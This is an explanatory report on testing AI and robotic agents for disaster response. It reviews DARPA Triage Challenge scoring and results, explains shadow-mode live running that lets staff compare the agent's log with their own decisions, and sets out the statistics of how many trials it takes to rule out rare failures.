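*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes field tests with 20 casualties, in which scoring rewarded speed as well as accuracy. A correct report on severe bleeding earned 4 points inside a "golden window", when treatment was likely to prevent death, and 2 points after it. Wrong and missing reports both earned nothing, so a team had no reason to hold back a guess. In the 2025 event, DARPA deducted points for wrong submissions (DARPA's *Systems competition*).

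Reliability was a major problem at first. DARPA's results show that six of the eleven teams in the 2024 event scored zero in at least two of the three runs. The 2025 event had two harder courses. The table gives the scores of the five best teams overall, in order, with each team's place on the course in brackets.

| Team | Night ambush | Attack on a C-130 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| DART | 192 (4th) | 536 (1st) |
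| RoboScout | 247 (3rd) | 383 (2nd) |
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 (1st) | 267 (4th) |
| PRONTO | 162 (6th) | 321 (3rd) |
| UAS-DTU | 278 (2nd) | 109 (6th) |

DART won the aircraft course by a wide margin but came fourth at night. Coordinated Robotics won the night course, one point ahead of UAS-DTU, which came sixth on the aircraft course. A buyer who had seen only one course would have chosen a different team depending on which course it was. Even two courses are a small sample, and the scores do not show how many casualties a team missed.

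Published analyses of such events can also make a system look better than it was. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) evaluates one team's method on two of three scenarios, because technical problems in the third, an aeroplane crash, left too little data. The researchers disclose this, and leaving out the third scenario is sensible for studying the method, but it makes the results a poor estimate of how the whole system would perform, since the next disaster may cause the same technical problems.

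*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) explains that teams in the early events sent their assessments to DARPA for scoring, though they could in principle send them to responders. Robots could therefore do well without helping anyone. The finals in Texas in November 2026 included medics. According to DARPA's *Systems competition* page for the finals, teams first had to pass separate tests of finding casualties, making a quick assessment, describing injuries and measuring vital signs. For the quick assessment, the organisers gave teams the casualties' positions, so that a robot that was bad at searching could still show how well it assessed them. Separate tests like these would also help an agency find out which part of its agent is failing.

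In the second part, robots and medics worked together. The score combined five measures:

- 25% for finding casualties quickly and accurately
- 25% for a quick and accurate first assessment
- 20% for the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time
- 15% for the right order of evacuation
- 15% for choosing the right people for the first vehicles

Only the third of these directly measures treatment. Teams also got 15 bonus points if their machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time. This bonus encourages independence, but it could penalise a robot that rightly stops to ask a person. An agency that wants its agent to hand over doubtful cases should not copy it.

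The University of Maryland's RoboScout won the $1.5 million first prize, ahead of DART (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*). RoboScout's robots marked casualties with colour-coded pins on the medics' tablets. DARPA's director claimed that the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of teams of people and machines, but a ranking of such teams can't prove that because it doesn't compare them with medics who have no robots.

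Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in…*, describes a University of Maryland rehearsal in Virginia that staged a crash of 13 vehicles with two dozen victims. Two drones and three robot dogs searched the scene for ten minutes before the medics went in. A fair comparison would send other medics into the same scene without robots and time both groups from the same moment. The ten-minute search counts as a delay if the medics could have entered straight away, but not if they were still in the ambulance.

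RoboScout's leader, Derek Paley, credits regular rehearsals for the team's success. "There are a million ways for a complex system like this to break," he said in the University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* (2025). An agency whose agent has worked only in an office should expect some failures on the first day of an exercise.

### Running live without authority

In the last stage of testing, the agent receives the same reports as the control room and records what it would have done, but cannot send a crew or a warning. This exposes it to real delays, outages and software updates, and to the real proportion of quiet nights. Staff can then compare its log with their own decisions.

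Duty officers should not see the agent's proposals while they work. If an officer sends a boat because the agent suggested it, the two decisions will agree even if both are wrong. One person outside the control room needs to watch the log and pass on any warning of a danger that everyone else has missed. The tester should then exclude that case from the comparison.

A year of live running gives several hundred quiet nights, enough for a fair estimate of how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The year may not include a single flood, so it gives much less evidence about how often the agent would miss one. The agency can still use the results to give the agent authority in steps, starting with marks on a screen, though those steps may never include evacuation.

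### How many trials rule out a rare failure?

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n for large n because ln 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and more if any fail.

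| Failures | 95% upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |

By this standard, most tests are small. Even a model that got all 233 DisasterBench tasks right could still fail 1.3% of similar tasks. A robot that correctly assessed all 20 casualties in a field test could still be wrong about 14% of the time. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is also not especially safe for a busy service. If the tool in New Orleans sorted 10,000 of the city's million calls a year, it would make ten mistakes a year at that rate.

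The trials also have to be independent. A tester could produce 3,000 replays by varying the records of 12 floods, but a fault that depends on something all 12 have in common, such as the same type of gauge, would never show up. If each flood counts as one trial, 12 successes leave an upper bound of about 22% on the failure rate. One town would need more than eight years to collect 3,000 nights of live running. Thirty towns could do it in 100 days, but a storm that hits ten of them on one night is closer to one trial than to ten. Most of the nights would also be dry, so they would reveal little about failures during a flood.

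Replaying past disasters with faults added to the records makes better use of a limited number of trials. Suppose a gauge fails in 1 of every 100 floods. It would take about 30,000 floods to see 300 such failures, but a tester with records of 300 different floods can remove the gauge's readings from each one. If the agent handles them all, its failure rate without a gauge is probably below 1%. Gauge failures would then cause it to fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 floods. This calculation covers only the faults the tester thought to include.

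Testing must start again after any change to the language model or the software around it, because the results apply only to the version tested. The agency can repeat the replays in a night or two, but a year of live running or a large exercise is harder to repeat. It should therefore avoid changing versions during the flood season unless it has to fix a serious fault.
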